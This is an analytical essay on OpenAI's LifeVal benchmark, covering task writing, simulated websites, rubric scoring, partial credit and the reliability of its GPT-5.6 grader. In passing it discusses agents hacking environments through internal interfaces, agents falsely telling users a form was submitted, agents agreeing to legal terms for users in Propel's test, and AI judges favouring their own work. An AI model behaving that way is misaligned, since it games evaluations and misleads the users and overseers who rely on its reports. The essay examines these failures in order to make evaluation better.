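OpenAI recruited mainly from existing pools of generalists who write tasks for a living. For rarer subjects, such as mould, it looked for experienced people through blogs and social media. It paid the writers as professional contractors, but Yang and colleagues don't give the rate, the number of writers or where they lived. The number matters because one writer could have based several tasks on their own life and ChatGPT history. If 20 people had written the 169 tasks, each would have written eight or nine on average.

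Yang and colleagues personally reviewed every proposed task to confirm that the writer had done it several times and lived with the results for more than a year. Sometimes they asked the writer for more information. They also held live online training sessions and office hours.

The one-year threshold makes sense because some mistakes take that long to show. A cheap roof repair may look fine until the next winter, and a parent may not realize for several months that a kindergarten's opening hours don't suit the family.

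The threshold excludes people doing something for the first time, who probably need the most help. Someone who has hired three nannies knows what to ask for, but a new parent might just type "help me find a nanny" and not think of first aid. LifeVal's requests may therefore be clearer than a typical user's, and a model that follows an experienced parent's list well might do worse if it had to write the list itself.

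### The problem of hindsight

The writer knows how the decision turned out, but the model has to choose beforehand. Suppose the writer is a parent who once hired a nanny with excellent references, and she left after two months because her journey took 90 minutes each way. The parent may want a criterion that every candidate the model recommends lives within half an hour. That is fair if the model has the candidates' addresses, since a sensible adviser would check them, but it would be unfair to expect the model to reject someone for a problem nobody could have foreseen.

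OpenAI's review process should catch the worst cases, because one reviewer must confirm that the task can be done with the information provided. Writers also recorded where the model could find what it needed to meet each criterion, such as a reference file, an old conversation or the web. Yang and colleagues used these labels to study personalization, but they should also help to identify criteria that rely on hindsight. If a writer can't say where the model could have learned something, the criterion probably depends on what happened later.

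These checks deal with missing facts, but hindsight can also affect how many points a criterion is worth. After that bad experience, the parent might give five points for a short journey and one for good references, although they would have done the opposite before hiring anyone. If no candidate has both, a model given all the facts can still pick the candidate who earns fewer points under the rubric.

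Writers also know only how their own choices turned out. A parent can say that the kindergarten they picked worked well, but not whether the one they turned down would have been better. A writer's experience is good evidence that an outcome was acceptable, but much weaker evidence that it was the best available.

### What goes into a task

The model gets the request and the writer's entire ChatGPT history, except for conversations the writer archived or deleted. The writer identifies the relevant excerpts, but the model has to find them among everything else. In one search that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a model looks through a folder of conversations and a folder of reference files for terms such as "student loan" and "registration".

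The history comes with ChatGPT's memories, few of which users write themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. It based 84% directly on what the user had told it, and the rest went further. If LifeVal's memories are similar, a model that treats them all as fact will sometimes be wrong.

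Reference files are documents that the writer adds for the task, such as medical test results or last semester's course schedule.

The writer supplies any other essential facts directly, as "additional task context". In ordinary use, a good assistant would ask for these, but Yang and colleagues don't describe any way for the model to question the writer during a rollout, so the writer has to provide them in advance. This makes the task fair, but LifeVal therefore doesn't test whether a model notices missing information and asks for it. The model also gets a hint, because any fact the writer supplies is probably important.

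The remaining components are the rubric, the environment and its starting state. For example, the inbox might already contain an email with the user's medical results.

The paper's dinner question shows how a writer can turn context into a rubric. Suppose the context shows that the user is a vegetarian who has eaten pasta for the past two nights and has half an hour to cook. The writer could set three criteria: the dish contains no meat, it isn't pasta again, and it takes no more than 30 minutes. A chickpea curry or a mushroom omelette would pass, and a steak would fail.

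The grader doesn't need any taste in food to apply these criteria, because the writer has already turned their own tastes into questions of fact. The rubric still can't measure whether the user would feel like eating curry tonight. The rubric would also be bad if it gave points only for the omelette the writer happened to cook, since the context doesn't rule out the curry.

In 凤凰网's version of the example, the model has to find a peanut allergy that the user mentioned six months earlier. The allergy isn't in the paper's example, but it shows why some criteria should be worth more than others, since peanuts could put the user in hospital while a third night of pasta would only be boring.

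### One task in full

The nanny search shows how the parts of a task fit together. The request is public, at least in 凤凰网's Chinese version, but the rest of the task isn't, so everything in the right-hand column below is invented for illustration.

| Component | Published | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Go through CVs and find three candidates for a full-time nanny for my daughter. They must know CPR and first aid, not smoke, and cost $25 to $30 an hour. | Nothing |
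| ChatGPT conversations | Nothing | While asking about a new job, the parent mentioned leaving home at 7:15 on Tuesdays. |
| ChatGPT memories | Nothing | The family has a dog. |
| Reference files | The request mentions CVs, but they aren't public. | Ten CVs, with each person's qualifications, hourly rate, availability and allergies |
| Additional task context | Nothing | The nanny will have to drive the daughter to swimming lessons. |
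| Environment | Nothing | An email account |
| Starting state | Nothing | An email from a candidate whose CV gives a rate of $28 an hour, saying that she now charges $32 |

The parent also writes a rubric. This one is invented too, and adds up to 20 points.

| Criterion | Where the model finds what it needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The answer names three candidates | Request | 2 |
| All three know CPR and first aid | CVs | 4 |
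| None of them smokes | CVs | 3 |
| All charge $25 to $30 an hour | CVs and email | 3 |
| All can start by 7:15 on Tuesdays | Past conversation and CVs | 3 |
| All can drive | Additional task context and CVs | 2 |
| None is allergic to dogs | Memory and CVs | 2 |
| The model doesn't contact any candidates | Request | 1 |

Suppose three of the ten candidates fail the requirements in the request, because one smokes, one has no first aid training and one charges $35. That leaves seven who look suitable. The email rules out the candidate who has raised her rate, and the old conversation rules out one who can't start before eight. One of the remaining five is allergic to dogs and another can't drive, so three are left.

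A model that read only the request and the CVs would have no reason to prefer any of the seven. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so it would have a 1 in 35 chance of picking the right three. The information needed to choose them is in the context, although the request looks complete without it.

The last criterion covers something the model shouldn't do. The parent asked for a shortlist, so a model that emailed the candidates to arrange interviews would have gone too far, even if the emails were excellent.

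The example also shows a limit to how much the writer's experience can help. Real CVs belong to people who probably never agreed to appear in an AI benchmark, so OpenAI would need to replace at least their personal details. If the candidates are invented, the parent can still draw on years of hiring nannies to choose the criteria, but has never employed any of the ten and so can't know who would be best with their daughter.

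### Simulated sites and a stored web

Yang and colleagues call the environments reinforcement learning environments. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that go well. A simulated website can be used for training as well as testing.

A simulated site makes the test easier to repeat. Live websites change their prices, layouts and stock, so two models tested a week apart could face different tasks. In a simulated inbox, every model can start with the same messages. OpenAI can also read a simulated site's records afterwards to see what the model did, which it couldn't do with a state government's computers.

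The other advantage is safety. Propel, a company that makes an app for people on food benefits, tested AI agents on online applications for SNAP, the food benefit in LifeVal's Texas example. According to Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP*, the agents found the right websites and started the application. At their best, they uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies in the information they had. But they also entered incorrect information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. This was an informal internal test with no real applicants, and Propel never submitted the forms. LifeVal tests a model's actions, including whether it submits a form, so its tasks have to let the model press the submit button. On the real Texas site, each attempt could send the state a false application.

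However, a simulated site may be easier to use than the real one. Government websites log people out halfway through a form, make them prove they aren't robots, and sometimes stop working. An agent that completes the simulated SNAP form might still get stuck on the state's login page. Yang and colleagues don't describe how closely their sites copy such problems, and they don't compare the models' results on simulated and real sites.

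Tasks can also require information from the wider web, such as reviews or local news. The model searches a stored copy of this information, which Yang and colleagues admit OpenAI doesn't freeze. The copy can therefore change between runs, and so can the scores on tasks that use it.

Suppose a family can spend $1,000 a month on a kindergarten, and the rubric gives points for choosing one that cost $900 when the parent wrote the task. If a newer copy of its website lists the fee as $1,100, a model that correctly rules out that kindergarten will lose those points, even though the same reasoning would have earned them before the update.

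Yang and colleagues say the simulated sites greatly reduce this problem, since most web interactions take place there. They don't report how many tasks rely on the stored web, or whether they ran all five models at about the same time. If they ran the older models months earlier, changes to the web copy could account for a little of the difference between models. OpenAI could avoid this by saving a dated copy and using it for every model. The copy would gradually go out of date, but this would affect every model equally.

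### How OpenAI checks the tasks

At least three people review each task before OpenAI accepts it. A peer reviewer, who is another task writer, judges whether the task is accurate, realistic and complete. If the subject calls for specialist knowledge, OpenAI chooses a peer who has it. A trained lead reviewer then checks that the task is hard enough and that the model can complete it with the information provided. A third expert gives the final approval.

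These reviewers can catch clear errors, such as a wrong tax deadline in a rubric. They are less able to question a writer's preferences. A peer who has hired nannies would notice if first aid were missing from the rubric, but couldn't judge whether this family should care more about driving or about experience with toddlers.

OpenAI also uses AI models to look for faults in the tasks. One model receives the complete task and attempts it. A second model reviews the attempt and sorts the failures by cause: the rubric, the prompt or context, the environment, or the first model. It then proposes corrections, and human reviewers decide whether to make them.

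Suppose the rubric for the nanny task gave points only for first aid certificates from the Red Cross, though the parent never specified the Red Cross. A model could choose three properly trained candidates and still lose the points. The reviewing model should identify the rubric as the problem and suggest accepting other certificates. But if the attempt failed because the model attempting the task didn't read the email about the higher rate, the mistake would be that model's, and OpenAI should leave the task unchanged.

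Other benchmarks have had such faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses AI models to audit benchmarks. Its makers tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks whose authors had confirmed 12 defects. Some made a task impossible, and others caused the grading to reject correct solutions. Different models were good at finding different kinds of defect, which suggests that OpenAI would do better to use several models for these checks. Yang and colleagues don't name the models they used.

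### Could the fixes make the test too easy?

Correcting a task can change the results. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), a study of errors in benchmarks, cites an audit of tests in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference answers was enough to change which methods ranked highest.

Such changes are welcome if the old rankings were wrong. But OpenAI's procedure starts from the models' failures, so it is much better at finding criteria that are too strict than criteria that are too lenient. If a rubric gives points for a wrong answer and the model gives that answer, there is no failure to investigate. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes some similar errors that went unnoticed because the reference answer and the check on it shared the same mistake.

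Suppose a model deserves 80 points on 100 criteria worth one point each. If five faulty criteria reject good work and five others accept bad work, the errors cancel out and the model still scores 80. If OpenAI then finds and fixes only the five that are too strict, the score rises to 85, which is less accurate even though each correction was justified.

Fixes to the context could have a similar effect. Suppose the model overlooks the memory about the dog and recommends the candidate with the allergy. A reviewer might decide that the task was unclear and add the dog to the request. The task would then be easier, and it would no longer test whether the model can use what it knows about the family. Yang and colleagues later found that the additional task context holds much of the personal information the tasks require. Such fixes could have contributed to that, but the writers may have put the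 information there from the start.

Some parts of the process have the opposite effect. The reviewing model can attribute a failure to the model that attempted the task, people make the final decision, and the lead reviewer has to reject tasks that are too easy. But Yang and colleagues don't explain how the lead reviewer judges difficulty. If a task counted as hard enough because one of OpenAI's models at the time had failed it, the benchmark would overrepresent that model's weaknesses, and later models would appear to have improved more than they had.

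The checks are still worth having, because a benchmark full of impossible tasks would be useless. They probably make LifeVal's absolute scores less reliable than its comparisons between similar OpenAI models, since a task that has become too easy is usually easier for all of them. Comparisons with other companies' models would be riskier. If OpenAI used only its own models to find unclear wording, it would have fixed the phrases that confused them and missed phrases that confuse only other models. OpenAI could settle much of this by reporting how many fixes the reviewers accepted and how the scores changed afterwards. Reviewing a random sample of successful attempts would also help to find criteria that are too lenient.

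### Consent and privacy

The writers took part voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. OpenAI de-identified their ChatGPT data before using it for research. In the tasks, the writers substituted synthetic details for any that could identify them, and Yang and colleagues did the same for personal information in the examples they published.

ChatGPT data needs this protection even when a user hasn't deliberately stored anything sensitive. Zannettou found that 28% of the memories in the study contained personal data as European data protection law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. A full conversation history will usually reveal more than these short memories, and may include details about relatives, friends and colleagues, who haven't consented. Yang and colleagues don't discuss these other people separately, or explain what happens to a finished task if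 its writer withdraws.

Removing names doesn't always make a task's writer anonymous, because the details that make a task personal often make its writer recognizable too. The person who is changing doctors decades after brain cancer, for example, has a history rare enough to help identify them if it appears alongside a home town and a profession. OpenAI can't simply delete that history, because the new doctor needs to know about it.

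Replacing details can also damage the task. If a parent changes the family's address in the kindergarten request, every old conversation about the commute has to change too. Otherwise the model could find two home towns and choose a kindergarten near the wrong one. The human reviewers may well have looked for such contradictions, but Yang and colleagues don't mention a specific check for them.

The need for consent probably also affected who took part. Many people would refuse to hand over years of conversations about their health, money and relationships, whatever the pay. Those who agreed may be less concerned about privacy than most, or may have used ChatGPT mainly for recipes and homework. They could also delete or archive anything embarrassing beforehand. LifeVal may therefore underrepresent the sensitive problems that people bring to an assistant.

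Privacy may also help explain why OpenAI hasn't released the tasks. For *GDPval*, it published 220 tasks with their prompts and reference files, and set up a public service for automated grading. Doing the same with LifeVal would mean publishing real people's chat histories, which would carry some risk even if they were de-identified. OpenAI could instead release a few tasks with invented histories, which would let outsiders examine the rubrics and simulated sites without exposing the writers.

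## How is an answer graded, and what counts as completing a task?

After each rollout, one AI grader awards points using the task writer's rubric and another checks whether the model cheated. LifeVal scores the share of points a model earns and sets no pass mark, so neither grader decides whether the model completed the task.

### What the primary grader receives

Yang and colleagues list six things the primary grader receives. The right-hand column shows how the grader could use each one to grade an application for food benefits.

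| What the grader receives | What it could check |
|---|---|
| The request | Whether the user wanted the form submitted or only drafted |
| Relevant conversations and memories | Whether the form includes a grandmother who, according to an old chat, lives with the family |
| The rubric items and their points | What to look for, and how much each item is worth |
| The model's final response | What the model told the user it had done |
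| Any files the model created | Whether a promised PDF exists and has the right contents |
| The state diff | Whether the benefits site received a form, and with what answers |

For example, the state diff might show that the user's account on the simulated benefits site started with no applications and ended with one that listed a household of three, a monthly income of $1,900 and the status "draft".

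OpenAI instructs the grader to score each rubric item independently, using only the evidence provided. The grader must check that any files the model claims to have created exist. For tasks with real side effects, such as sending an email or placing an order, it must consider the state diff. It may give credit only for actions the model completed.

Independent scoring stops a well-written final message from earning points for a form with the wrong date of birth. But it also means the grader has to award the other points even when one mistake has made the rest of the work useless.

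The task writer has more responsibility because of the rule about evidence. The six inputs don't include the reference files or the additional task context, although OpenAI may attach some of them to the request. In the invented nanny task, one criterion was that all three candidates can drive. A grader without the CVs couldn't check that, so the parent would need to name the suitable candidates in the rubric.

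The six inputs also don't include a log of the model's steps, so the primary grader mainly judges results. A model that took four hours can earn the same points as one that took ten minutes. If a model read private emails unrelated to the task, the state diff might not show it, because reading an email needn't change the inbox in any important way. The diff could also miss a mistake that the model later reversed. If the model ordered the wrong groceries, cancelled the order and placed the right one, the diff would show the first order only if the simulated shop kept a record of it.

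Grading an answer is easier than producing one because the grader gets the relevant parts of the writer's ChatGPT history and a list of what to look for, while the model being tested has to search the whole history. Both graders use GPT-5.6, one of the five models OpenAI tested. In a small check, its average grade was close to that of human graders.

### The hack grader

A simulated website has internal interfaces that let software work with the site's data without going through the pages a person would see. If a model used one, the state diff might show a submitted application even though the model never completed the form. The primary grader could then give full credit for something the model couldn't have done on a real site.

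The hack grader checks whether the assistant accessed the environment's internal interfaces. Yang and colleagues treat any such access as hacking, because real sites are unlikely to leave similar interfaces open to an assistant.

It is slightly unclear whether the resulting score of zero applies to a single rollout or to the whole task. In the paper, the "sample" receives the zero, but the same word refers to a whole task in the explanation of how OpenAI averages the scores. The single-rollout reading is more natural. On that reading, a model that scored 0.9 in three rollouts of a task and hacked the environment in a fourth would score 0.675 for the task. If the zero applied to the whole task, the model would score 0 for it, despite the other three rollouts.

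A severe penalty makes sense for a company that uses the benchmark to improve its models. If the penalty were only a few points, OpenAI could mistake a model that was getting better at shortcuts for one that was getting better at filling in forms. But the penalty also makes the score combine how well a model does the tasks with how often it hacks. A model that would otherwise average 90%, but hacks the environment in one rollout out of 20, would score 85.5%. That score alone wouldn't distinguish it from a model that never hacks but makes slightly more mistakes.

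The rule also doesn't cover false reports. A model that falsely tells a user it has submitted a benefits application hasn't accessed any internal interface, so it loses only the points that depend on the submission or on an accurate report. The false report could be much worse for the user than the hack, since the real benefits site probably has no such interface to misuse.

### From points to a percentage

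OpenAI calculates the headline score in three steps:

reward for a rollout = points earned ÷ points available, or 0 if the model hacked the environment

score for a task = average reward over all rollouts of the task

LifeVal score = 100 × (sum of the 169 task scores ÷ 169)

The paper doesn't explicitly state the division in the first line. Park noticed that the announcement doesn't define the reward either, although its chart shows rewards from 0 to 1. But Yang and colleagues say that each rubric item has a number of available points, and they report rubric grades as percentages, so the obvious reading is that points earned are divided by points available. OpenAI also scores its life sciences benchmark this way. Liu, Ho and colleagues state the formula in *LifeSciBench*, and OpenAI called the result "rubric reward" when it announced that benchmark in June 2026.

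Yang and colleagues don't say how many times OpenAI ran each task, or whether the grader can award part of the points for a criterion. They also don't mention negative points. Liu and colleagues' rubrics can penalize features of an answer as well as reward them. If LifeVal's rubrics can't, a model that completes an application and then sends an embarrassing email to the user's landlord would lose points only if the writer had included a criterion against it.

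Dividing the points earned by the points available puts every task on the same scale. A 100-point rubric counts the same as a 10-point one, so one point in the shorter rubric has ten times the effect on the headline score. Each task contributes at most 1/169 of the total, or about 0.6 percentage points.

### Four attempts at a benefits form

Suppose a user asks the model to fill in and submit an application for food benefits. The rubric has six criteria, each graded all or nothing. The rubric and the attempts are invented.

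| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The form lists all three members of the household | 3 |
| It gives the correct monthly income | 4 |
| It gives the correct rent and bills | 3 |
| The latest payslip is attached | 2 |
| The model submits the form | 5 |
| The final message correctly says whether the form has been submitted | 3 |
| Total | 20 |

Four attempts could then score as follows. In the two that end with a draft, the site saves the draft, so the state diff shows the answers.

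| Attempt | Form and payslip (12) | Submission (5) | Accurate report (3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a correct form | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Drafts a correct form and says it still needs submitting | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Drafts a correct form but says it has submitted it | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Submits a form with the wrong income | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.80 |

The two drafts contain the same work. After an accurate report, the user can check the form and submit it in a few minutes, but after a false one, the family may wait weeks for a decision on an application that nobody has received. The false report loses only three points, and only because the rubric has a criterion for accuracy. OpenAI's instructions stop a model from gaining credit for a false claim, but they don't by themselves deduct points for it. Without the accuracy criterion, both drafts would earn 12 points out of 17,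 or 0.71.

The form with the wrong income scores higher than the honest draft, although it could cause the family more trouble. The writer could reduce this problem by giving the income more points, but no choice of points solves it completely. A form with the wrong income and an unsubmitted form would both score below half marks only if the income and submission were each worth more than half of the points, which is impossible. A rubric that only adds up points therefore can't reflect an application's need for both a correct income and submission.

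Averaging several rollouts makes the result harder to interpret. A model would score 78.3% on the task even if it submitted the correct form in only one of three attempts, wrote the honest draft in another and made the false claim in the third.

### What a score of 80.6% means

Park warns against reading GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% as the share of tasks it completed. That reading would be correct only if every attempt earned either all of its points or none, in which case the score would be equivalent to about 136 perfect tasks out of 169. A model that earned exactly 80.6% of the points on every task would have the same score without completing any task perfectly.

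The true number lies somewhere between those extremes, depending on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose each task had six equally valuable criteria and the model had an 80.6% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would then meet all six only about 27% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster, since a model that never finds the right website will miss several criteria at once. That would leave more of the other attempts flawless, so the share of perfect attempts would probably be higher than 27%, but it couldn't exceed 80.6%.

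Yang and colleagues define a model's "failure rate" as the average of 1 minus the reward. A model with an average reward of 80.6% therefore has a failure rate of 19.4%, meaning that it missed 19.4% of the available credit on average. The term makes it easy to think that the model failed about one task in five, but it could have missed some of that credit in attempts that most people would call successful.

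A perfect score may also be too strict a definition of success. If a model submits a correct application but omits one minor detail from its final message, the user would probably consider the task done. Counting completed tasks therefore requires deciding which shortcomings a user could accept, and neither the paper nor the announcement specifies them. According to the announcement's page description, LifeVal measures how well AI "helps people complete everyday tasks". That is accurate as a description of help, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that LifeVal measures completion.

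### The published example scores

Besides the 93.1% for the kindergarten search, 杨 reports scores of 98.0% for organizing flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes. All three are well above the 80.6% average, so they make overall performance on the benchmark look better than it is. 凤凰网 describes other examples without giving their scores.

The examples do show that the benchmark includes tasks on which a model earns nearly all of the points, but not how reliably it finishes them, which would matter a great deal to a family that used the assistant only once. Suppose OpenAI ran the kindergarten task four times. A model could average 93.1% by losing a few minor points each time, perhaps for leaving the price of lunch out of its comparison. It could also get that average from three perfect attempts and one that scored 72.4% because it never submitted the enrolment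 form.

The score for the meal plan has a similar problem. The model could have lost the other 9.6% by leaving out a shopping list, which would be a small annoyance, or by including meals unsuitable for someone with diabetes, which could be dangerous. OpenAI could make these examples much more informative by publishing each rubric and showing which points the model lost.

### LifeSciBench reports both measures

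OpenAI published both an average score and a pass rate for LifeSciBench, its set of 750 research tasks in the life sciences. The task rubrics have 25 criteria on average. Liu and colleagues calculate the normalized score by dividing points earned by points available, then averaging over tasks. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Normalized score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
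| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialized for the life sciences, earned well over half of the points but passed little more than a third of the tasks. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but the relative gaps between them differ. GPT-Rosalind's normalized score is about 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, while its pass rate is about 40% higher.

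The difference comes partly from tasks on which a model earned many of the points but rarely enough to pass. Liu and colleagues found 109 tasks on which GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20% of the time. It might have found the right evidence but missed a constraint, left a calculation unfinished, or failed to turn its reasoning into a useful decision.

These results don't show what LifeVal's pass rate would be. LifeSciBench tasks require a written answer to a scientific question, so there is no form to submit. The scores are also much lower. A model that averages 57.6% must score below 70% on many tasks, but a model that averages 80.6%, as on LifeVal, could reach 70% on all of them. Its pass rate could also be as low as about 35%, if those attempts were perfect and the rest scored just under 70%. With the same pass mark, LifeVal's pass rate could therefore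 be higher or lower than the headline score.

Epoch AI's page *CL-bench Life* describes another benchmark of everyday tasks, with 405 tasks based on material such as personal messages, scattered notes and activity records. That benchmark also uses rubrics, but its headline figure is the percentage of tasks solved. A model could therefore score much lower on it than on LifeVal without being any worse at the work.

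### The case for and against partial credit

Partial credit shows progress before a model can finish a task. Suppose an older model finds the benefits website and gives up, while a newer one fills in the whole form correctly but doesn't submit it. With only pass or fail, both would score zero, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the scores that the newer model was close to success or that submission was the step to work on next. This is a strong argument for partial credit at a company that uses the benchmark to decide what to improve.

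Unfinished work can also be valuable in itself. If six of the seven dinners in a meal plan are suitable, the user can replace the seventh. A shortlist with two good nannies and one unsuitable candidate could still save a parent an evening. Many everyday tasks have no natural point at which a bad result becomes a good one, so a pass mark would be artificial. With a pass mark of 70%, an answer that earned 69% of the points would get no credit.

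Partial credit also helps a small benchmark distinguish between similar models, because scores with partial credit usually vary less from task to task than passes and fails do. If LifeVal gave only passes and fails, and a model passed 80.6% of the 169 tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone would be about 6 percentage points in either direction. With partial credit and an assumed standard deviation of 25 percentage points across tasks, it would be about 4 points.

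Some tasks produce nothing useful until they reach a certain point. An application that is 90% complete when the deadline passes may be worth nothing to the applicant. A plane ticket for the wrong day may also be worthless, even if the model found a cheap fare and used the credit card points correctly. Yang and colleagues list "Required action not completed" among the ways models fail, and say that it became more common with GPT-6 Astra.

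Partial credit also doesn't account for the time users spend checking answers. A user who knows that their assistant usually gets about 80% of things right, but not which things it got wrong, has to check the whole application, which may take nearly as long as filling it in. An assistant that did four applications in five perfectly and openly gave up on the fifth could have the same average score, but its work would need much less checking.

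Averaging the scores can also distort a developer's priorities. Raising the scores on ten tasks from 80% to 90% adds as much to the LifeVal score as raising one from 0% to 100%. Those ten gains might come from tidier final messages, which make the model more pleasant to use, or from submitting forms that it used to leave as drafts. The average rises by the same amount in both cases, although submitting the forms matters far more to users.

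OpenAI could easily publish both measures, as it did for LifeSciBench, because it already has the reward for every rollout. It wouldn't have to release any tasks or personal data. But the same 70% pass mark would work badly for the invented benefits form. The honest draft would pass with 75% and the form with the wrong income would pass with 80%, so only the draft with the false claim would fail.

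LifeSciBench has this problem too. In a sample task from Liu and colleagues, a model analyses tissue data from a patient with cervical cancer and recommends the one or two most promising treatments. Only 22 of the 76 points in the published rubric depend on choosing a target or a drug for this patient. A model could pass with 71% without recommending a treatment, by earning the other 54 points for its analysis, its list of possible targets and a caveat.

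A better pass rule would let the task writer mark some criteria as essential and count an attempt as complete only if it met all of them. OpenAI could still use the full rubric to measure partial progress. For the benefits form, the essential criteria would be the correct household, income and costs, the payslip, and the submission. For a meal plan, the writer might mark only the criteria that protect the parent's health. LifeVal's task writers are well placed to make these choices because they have done the tasks themselves and know which mistakes they could have tolerated.

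## Does the automated grader agree with people?

In the one comparison OpenAI has published, the automated grader and a group of people gave almost the same average grade. But the comparison covers only 30 rollouts, all by GPT-5.5.

### OpenAI's check

The primary grader was GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before and while it acts. To test it, Yang and colleagues took one GPT-5.5 rollout from each of 30 tasks and asked 17 human trainers to grade them with the task rubrics. The trainers' mean grade was 83.61%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 84.20%. Across the 30 rollouts, the correlation between the mean human grade and GPT-5.6 Sol's grade was 0.864, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

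This is evidence that GPT-5.6 did not often believe false claims of success that people saw through. If it had, its average should have been well above theirs.

Equal averages can hide errors that cancel out, though. If people gave two rollouts 100% and 60%, and GPT-5.6 gave both 80%, the averages would match even though both of GPT-5.6's grades were 20 points off. The correlation helps to rule this out, but 30 rollouts are too few to measure it precisely. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation to a scale (z) on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

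z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.864) ÷ (1 − 0.864)) = 1.309

standard error = 1 ÷ √(30 − 3) = 0.1925

95% interval for z = 1.309 ± 1.96 × 0.1925 = 0.932 to 1.686

Converting the two ends back gives a correlation between about 0.73 and 0.93. This range is approximate because the method assumes the grades follow a bell curve, and grades that average 84% and can't exceed 100% probably don't.

A correlation of 0.864 still allows sizeable disagreements about single rollouts. If the human and automated grades both have a standard deviation of 20 points, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.864)), or about 10 points. Random errors this large would mostly cancel out over 169 tasks, leaving an error of less than one point in the headline score. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out, and the check can't rule out a moderate one. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.6's true average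 bias could be anywhere from about 3 points too strict to 4.5 points too lenient.

A few very bad rollouts could also account for most of the correlation. Suppose people and GPT-5.6 both gave three rollouts 27% and graded the other 27 at around 90%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even if their grades for those 27 were unrelated, the overall correlation would be about 0.86. The grader could then identify failures but couldn't distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one, which it has to do when comparing strong models. A chart of the 30 pairs of grades would show whether this happened.

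Yang and colleagues don't report how often people and GPT-5.6 agreed on individual rubric criteria. Their totals would match even if a person gave three points for the correct income and none for the payslip, while GPT-5.6 did the reverse. This matters beyond the headline score because the paper also uses results on individual criteria to study personalization.

The paper also doesn't report how well the 17 trainers agreed with one another. The phrase "mean human grade" suggests that several people graded the same rollout in at least some cases. Averaging their grades would reduce the effect of individual quirks, so GPT-5.6 might agree less with any one person than with the average.

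### Which rollouts OpenAI checked

The 30 rollouts were better than GPT-5.5's usual work. They averaged about 84%, while on the whole benchmark GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-6 Astra's 80.6%. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the tasks. Good rollouts are a weak test of whether the grader is too lenient, because it can only give undeserved credit for criteria the model failed, and people withheld only about 16% of the credit in this sample.

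People also didn't grade any rollouts by GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, which are harder for an automated grader to spot, and GPT-5.6 might grade its own work more leniently than GPT-5.5's.

The confidence intervals in the paper's charts don't allow for any of this. Yang and colleagues calculated them by resampling the automated grades, so they show how much the scores vary, assuming the grader is right.

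### GPT-5.6 as a judge of its own work

AI judges tend to favour their own answers, which is known as self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol and seven other models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers with their authorship hidden. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

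All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest bias, at 2.94 places. On average, it ranked its own answers between first and second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

That result is worrying because LifeVal uses the same model as its grader, though it doesn't ask GPT-5.6 to rank anything. When the judges in the medical study gave scores from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers only 0.32 points higher than the other judges did, about 6% of the scale. This difference is hard to interpret because some judges give every model lower scores than other judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra, a sister model, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. No doctors had checked the rankings, so GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been right to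 rank some of its own answers higher.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting different models' answers in a common style reduced the bias, which supports this explanation. The paper also reports self-preference in reasoning models, so there is no reason to expect GPT-5.6's long deliberation to remove it.

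Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied grading much closer to LifeVal's, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. They took the criteria that answers had failed and measured how much more often a judge wrongly marked them as met for its own answers than for those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with many subjective criteria, GPT-5's grading raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, measured against the majority verdict of five judges. LifeVal's check on 30 rollouts could easily miss a bias of that size.

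Objective criteria didn't eliminate the judges' bias toward their own work. In one experiment, the judges had to decide whether computer programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one written by an unrelated model. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 very rarely made this mistake with other models' programs. When it judged whether responses followed simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratio was about 1.5, and the margin of error was too wide to show any bias.

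LifeVal's state diff should reduce self-preference more than an objective criterion does alone, because it shows the grader what the model did, whereas a judge reading a program has to work out what the program would do. If the rubric requires a monthly income of $1,900 and the submitted form gives $1,600, even a biased grader has little scope to pass it. Self-preference should therefore matter little for submitted forms, bookings and orders.

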